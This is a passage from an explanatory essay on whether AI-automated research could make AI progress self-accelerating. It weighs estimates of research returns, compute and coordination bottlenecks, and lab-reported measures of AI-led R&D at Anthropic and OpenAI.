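They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute. Each doubling of efficiency then adds about 4.5 ECI points.

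With an *r* of 1, progress keeps its pace only if each 4.5-point gain in model score doubles research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the meantime Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

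Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also applies only to people's work, and research depends on compute too. If people's work has a weight of one-third and compute has the rest, quadrupling people's output raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

However, the recent effect may be much stronger than the average over 16 points. If the last four points doubled research effort, the gain was about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on *r*. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while inputs triple, *r* is 2.1 and AI needs to add only about 7% per point. Comparing 9% with 15% is a reasonable first estimate, but small changes in the assumptions would reverse the result.

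The share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers offers another check, because it should reflect how much those researchers contribute if companies divide their budgets sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues combine this share with a rough estimate that improving an AI researcher by one ECI point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of it. For each point to add 15% to research effort, companies would then have to spend at least half of those budgets on running AI researchers, but no company publishes the share it spends.

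Crossing the threshold might speed up growth only temporarily, because AI will probably improve some algorithms much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half of the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even eliminating its cost would only double training efficiency. Acceleration would stop unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

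Another possibility is that AI speeds up progress only in areas where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Better AI could then produce better training algorithms at an accelerating rate without a matching improvement in less measurable skills, such as judgment.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli replaces the single condition with two. For progress to accelerate, AI's capability and efficiency must both improve quickly. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks, and people must do the ones that AI cannot. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

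If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. If tasks can partly substitute for each other, as Tadepalli assumes, unlimited AI labor on half of them raises output at most sixfold, because people can concentrate on the other half. If no task could substitute for another, output would only double.

If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. It gains no additional AI labor, so its research effort soon stops growing.

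Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, a continuous rate of 0.92, and research staff about 2.4-fold, a rate of 0.86, so the estimated return is 1.07.

METR's figures since 2023 show time horizon doubling every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of 96 METR tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. Together with the growth in staff and the assumption about substitution, these figures give a return on capability of 3.45.

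| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and the model leaves out some important obstacles, including the need for experimental compute, so it is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration.

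Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, which ranged from about 9% to 3.2-fold a year. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The estimated return on efficiency also depends on which research inputs are counted. Tadepalli counts only staff and gets 1.07. Using the 3.2-fold yearly growth that Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI's staff and compute combined would lower the estimate to about 0.8.

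The capability estimate depends on treating METR's tasks as typical of AI research. METR chose them to test AI systems, so real research may contain many more tasks that take weeks or months. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for this input, the return on capability would be about 1.4, which is still high enough to make up for harder research. It would fall below 1 if tasks also couldn't substitute for each other.

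But the model may be too pessimistic because it treats AIs as merely cheaper workers. An AI that chose research directions better than any human could make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would.

Tadepalli's results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether AI now helps enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if past trends continued. AI could help too little in 2026 and still help enough later.

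### Experiments still need chips

AI researchers cannot replace the computing power needed to test ideas. If each new idea requires a large experiment, a company with a fixed number of chips gains little from a million more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If researchers and compute can easily replace each other, the companies should have moved more of their spending to compute. If research needs them in fixed proportions, cheaper compute should hardly have changed the ratio of compute to researchers.

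The study measured this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. Its main estimate was 2.58. Any value above 1 means extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, so an *r* above 1 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

But experiments may have to grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many experiments each company could afford at close to the size of its largest models. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without more experiments, and progress would accelerate only if φ were above 1. But then a fixed number of human researchers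 would already be making ever-faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. They include only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of experimental compute. They assumed that experimental compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would bias the results only if the true ratio changed over time, which it probably did as the companies grew.

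Compute and researchers may also be able to partly replace each other. Ho and Whitfill's calculation that the effective return falls by two-thirds applies in this intermediate case, so *r* has to exceed 3 instead of 1. Few published estimates of *r* are that high.

One reply is that better researchers choose more promising ideas and waste fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that today's algorithms may work best in large training runs partly because companies could afford such runs and so had little reason to look for alternatives. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories sometimes do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods there are.

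### Dividing the work

Even with plenty of chips, companies may struggle to use a huge number of AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds on the objection that Jones's equation sets no limit on the pace of research. However many researchers join a project, they still have to find possible improvements, test them and repeat.

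Every training run also includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so each experiment takes time even if more chips allow more experiments to run at once. Suppose that doubling efficiency takes ten week-long rounds of experiments, each planned using the results of the last. Extra researchers could not bring the doubling time below ten weeks unless they found a way to use fewer or faster rounds.

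Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell calls the tools and methods for this "parallelization technology" and adds it to the usual growth model. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to coordinate them. There are three possible outcomes if *r* is above 1:

- If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, progress accelerates as in the usual model.
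- If coordination improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but more gradually.
- If coordination only keeps pace with the technology, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since each new copy can start with everything the others have learned. That could greatly raise the number who can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together.

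Past growth rates provide little evidence about when adding more researchers stops helping, because companies have never had so many that coordinating them was the main problem. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Fixing the period would separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

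### Easy gains first

AI systems may also run out of discoveries they can make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches.

Write *h* for the share of possible improvements within the AI's reach, and *x* and *y* for spending on people and on AI. The constants *a* and *b* measure how quickly each of them finds improvements. The share still undiscovered is

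h · e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) · e^(−ax)

Spending more on AI shrinks only the first term, the undiscovered improvements that AI can reach. If AI can reach 40% of the improvements and people have not started looking, at least 60% will remain undiscovered however much is spent on AI. Once AI has found the improvements it can reach, people make progress at the same proportional rate as before. A new AI model therefore brings a one-time gain rather than a permanently faster pace.

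Evidence from the first half of 2026 fits this description. In March, Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try to improve his training code for a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that worked, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants had set 77 records by then, only four of them with credited AI help. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each, while the Muon optimizer, which people invented, saved 21%.

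METR later measured the effect of spending more on agents in the same contest. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but people could keep finding more.

This is good evidence against counting many copies of a weak AI researcher as equivalent to a strong one. It is weaker evidence about progress over several generations of models, because each new model may find improvements that the previous one could not. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for self-sustaining progress is that each doubling of one generation's time horizon leads, without human help, to more than one doubling of the next generation's. Whether this condition holds depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for the current generation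 to find.

AI's record in mathematics suggests that it can soon solve problems that were at first too hard for it. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as picking off the easiest of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, with about 50 solved and 600 left. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. AI research may not follow the same path, because ideas for training large models are harder to check than mathematical proofs.

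Because new AI models come out every few months, a series of one-time gains could look like steady, faster progress. The simplest version of the model also leaves out human discoveries that can open up new easy improvements for AI.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates AI's role in the company's research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

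To produce these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how much of the task was automated. The ratings could be biased because Claude was assessing itself. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact share, if Claude applied the same standards to both months.

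A 26% share does not mean that research is 26% faster, because the slow tasks may still determine the pace if Claude leads the ones that were already quick. But AI has improved at some work that people expected to remain human. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

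OpenAI's figures are based on how much its researchers use coding agents. In July it reported that the share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, coding agents now use a tenth of research compute. That is a big change, but far smaller than a 100-fold increase in research.

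OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power.

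People still directed much of the work. They had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they used agents very little for high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

Estimates of the overall speedup are more modest. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported.

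*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, casts doubt on both numbers and suggests that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. If overall progress scales as a fixed power of researchers' speed, quadrupling that speed would make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's view and 1.3 times on Anthropic's. The disagreement is largely about how much bottlenecks, such as limited compute for experiments, hold researchers back.

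### Has progress kept up with the extra effort?

If AI has greatly increased research input but progress hasn't sped up to match, that would be evidence that returns are lower than most estimates suggest. For example, suppose research input goes from tripling each year to growing ninefold each year, while algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling. If that continues for long enough, the implied *r* falls from 1 to 0.5.

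A sudden increase in input should have a quicker effect. With a λ of 0.6, doubling research input should speed up progress by a factor of about 1.5 once the new results reach finished models. If the pace doesn't change, either returns are lower than expected or the input didn't really double.

Counting agent-workdays as human workdays could overstate research labor. If each of OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday were worth a human workday, agents would have more than quadrupled the company's research labor. If each were worth a tenth as much, the increase would have been only 31%. Disappointing progress would be strong evidence of low research returns in the first case but not in the second.

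Progress does not seem to have slowed so far. METR's central estimate in October was that capabilities at Anthropic had recently advanced about twice as fast as before. The size of the change depends on where one places the break between the old trend and the new one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's calculations from the spring, which used its internal version of the ECI. The growth rate rose 1.9-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.6. The higher estimate depends heavily on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

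That jump is hard to attribute to AI-led research. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April, but it estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February. AI could still have contributed by helping people work faster, or the jump could have come mainly from a larger model or better training methods.

The increase in AI-led work between February and August should mostly affect later models. If Claude's share keeps rising and Anthropic's models improve no faster than they did in the spring, either the work Claude leads adds little or the returns to research are low.
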